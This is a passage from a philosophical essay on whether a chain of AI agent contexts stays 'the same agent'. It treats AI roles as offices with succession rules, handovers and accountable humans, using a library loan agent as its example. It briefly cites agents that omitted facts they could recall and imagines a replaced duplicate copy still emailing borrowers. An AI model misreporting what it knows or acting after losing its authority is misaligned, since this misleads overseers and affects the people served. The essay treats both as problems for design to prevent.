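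Natangelo adds that starting afresh each time with the same model and instructions gives only "stateless sameness". For real continuity, he requires earlier commitments to constrain later behaviour in a way that the present prompt alone could not reproduce. He regards a log as a passive record and wants a lasting state that governs the output as the system produces it. Each context in a chain receives everything from earlier contexts through the text it reads, so a chain apparently fails this test however complete its log is. He thinks a system without lasting state is unlikely to pass, though he doesn't rule it out.

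The nine-seat court would also fail Natangelo's standard, which measures whether somebody is still dealing with the same someone. Its new judges know the footpath ruling because they have read it, they write in their own voices, and they may change the court's position on matters their predecessors cared about deeply. People often want a companion or a therapist to meet that standard. If a friend died and a stranger who had read all the friend's letters took over the correspondence, the stranger would not be the friend. People who write to a bishop about a leaking roof are not concerned with whether the bishop is still the same person.

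Natangelo limits the test to systems that people present as lasting partners and exempts tools and assistants that are useful within one session. His framework is conceptual and has no procedure or pass mark, so nobody has results from it. Two of his requirements still apply to an office. Corrections should bind the next holder, and so should the limits of the role. If context 1's discovery about the odd date format does not reach context 3, the library's borrowers suffer whether or not anyone regards the chain as someone.

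### Two copies of one log

Suppose that after context 3 a colleague of the developer copies the log to another server and resumes it there. Either copy could truthfully describe how step 1 went. Menon compares this to Parfit's cases of fission, in which one person divides into two people who both remember the earlier life. Jansen's argument about rival groups implies that the copies can't both be identical with the earlier agent. The decision history up to the split can't settle which copy, if either, is that agent, because both have all of it.

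A succession rule resolves the simplest version of the objection. If the position belongs to whatever is running in the session that the developer authorized, the colleague's copy has the records but none of the powers, just as nine retired judges who meet with a full set of law reports have no power to decide cases.

Suppose the developer mistakes a slow first session for a crashed one and authorizes a replacement. Both copies then have valid permission. The numbered handovers in Zhao and Zhao's persistent agents are meant for this case. For the library, the repository would have to reject work sent under an old number, because a slow copy may not know it has been replaced. The rule then always determines which copy is current, and nobody has to compare the copies' memories or characters. The cardinals of 1378 also had a rule of election, but nobody had the authority to decide whether Urban's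 election had satisfied it.

The rule can't undo what both copies did before anyone noticed. If the slow copy emailed three hundred borrowers about overdue books, they still received those emails, even though the copy had already lost its position. Courts face this problem when an official's appointment turns out to be invalid. In American law, the de facto officer doctrine can keep the official's past acts valid to protect people who relied on them. A chain would need a similar provision for work done by the copy that lost its position.

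Two people may also apply the rule differently. If the developer and her colleague both have administrators' rights and each promotes a different copy, "the authorized copy" describes both. Somebody above them then has to decide between the copies, as with the two assemblies of the Free Church.

Sometimes there is no dispute, because the developer wants two copies, one for the oldest loans and one for the rest. She can say that one continues the original position and the other is its assistant, or she can close the original position and create two new ones, as Congress did when it divided Dakota Territory into two states in 1889. The rule and her decision under it determine which copy may upload and which must report to her.

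Someone who thinks of the chain as a mind will still want to know which copy is the one that did step 1. The rule doesn't answer that, and it would be odd if a change in the developer's settings could. On the office view, there is nothing more to find out, since both copies descend from context 3 in the same way and only one has its powers. That is a reason to be careful about what "the same agent" means after a split, but it isn't a defect in the rule.

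### What the library's chain would need

For each context, the log should record which model ran, what text it started from and when the context ended. People could then trace a wrong due date to context 3 long after context 3 had ended. The log should also name a person or company that is accountable for the mistake.

The harness should supply the position's powers, limits and standing corrections on every call, not only when a session opens. Asking an agent who it is would be a poor check of this, because many of Fraile Navarro's agents conversed normally under the wrong identity and many of Zhao and Zhao's left out facts they could recall. A better check would be to change the model halfway through a task and see whether the new one still refuses to touch the live system, knows about the date format and finishes the job. An agent that passed would be a better successor than one that failed,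 even if only the second kept the old name.

The repository should accept work from one copy at a time, under a rule the copies can't change. The terms of the position should specify who decides when two people back different copies, and what happens to work the losing copy has already done.

Engineers could build all of this without anyone outside the library noticing. To answer the sceptic who sees only a backup program with better notes, the position would also need terms that the developer can't change on her own in the middle of the task, and someone else with the right to insist on them. The library might promise borrowers, for instance, that a named agent handles every dispute about a loan record, that the agent may cancel a fine but not impose one, and that open disputes pass to its replacement. A borrower whose dispute disappeared when model B replaced model A could then complain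 that the library had broken its own rule.
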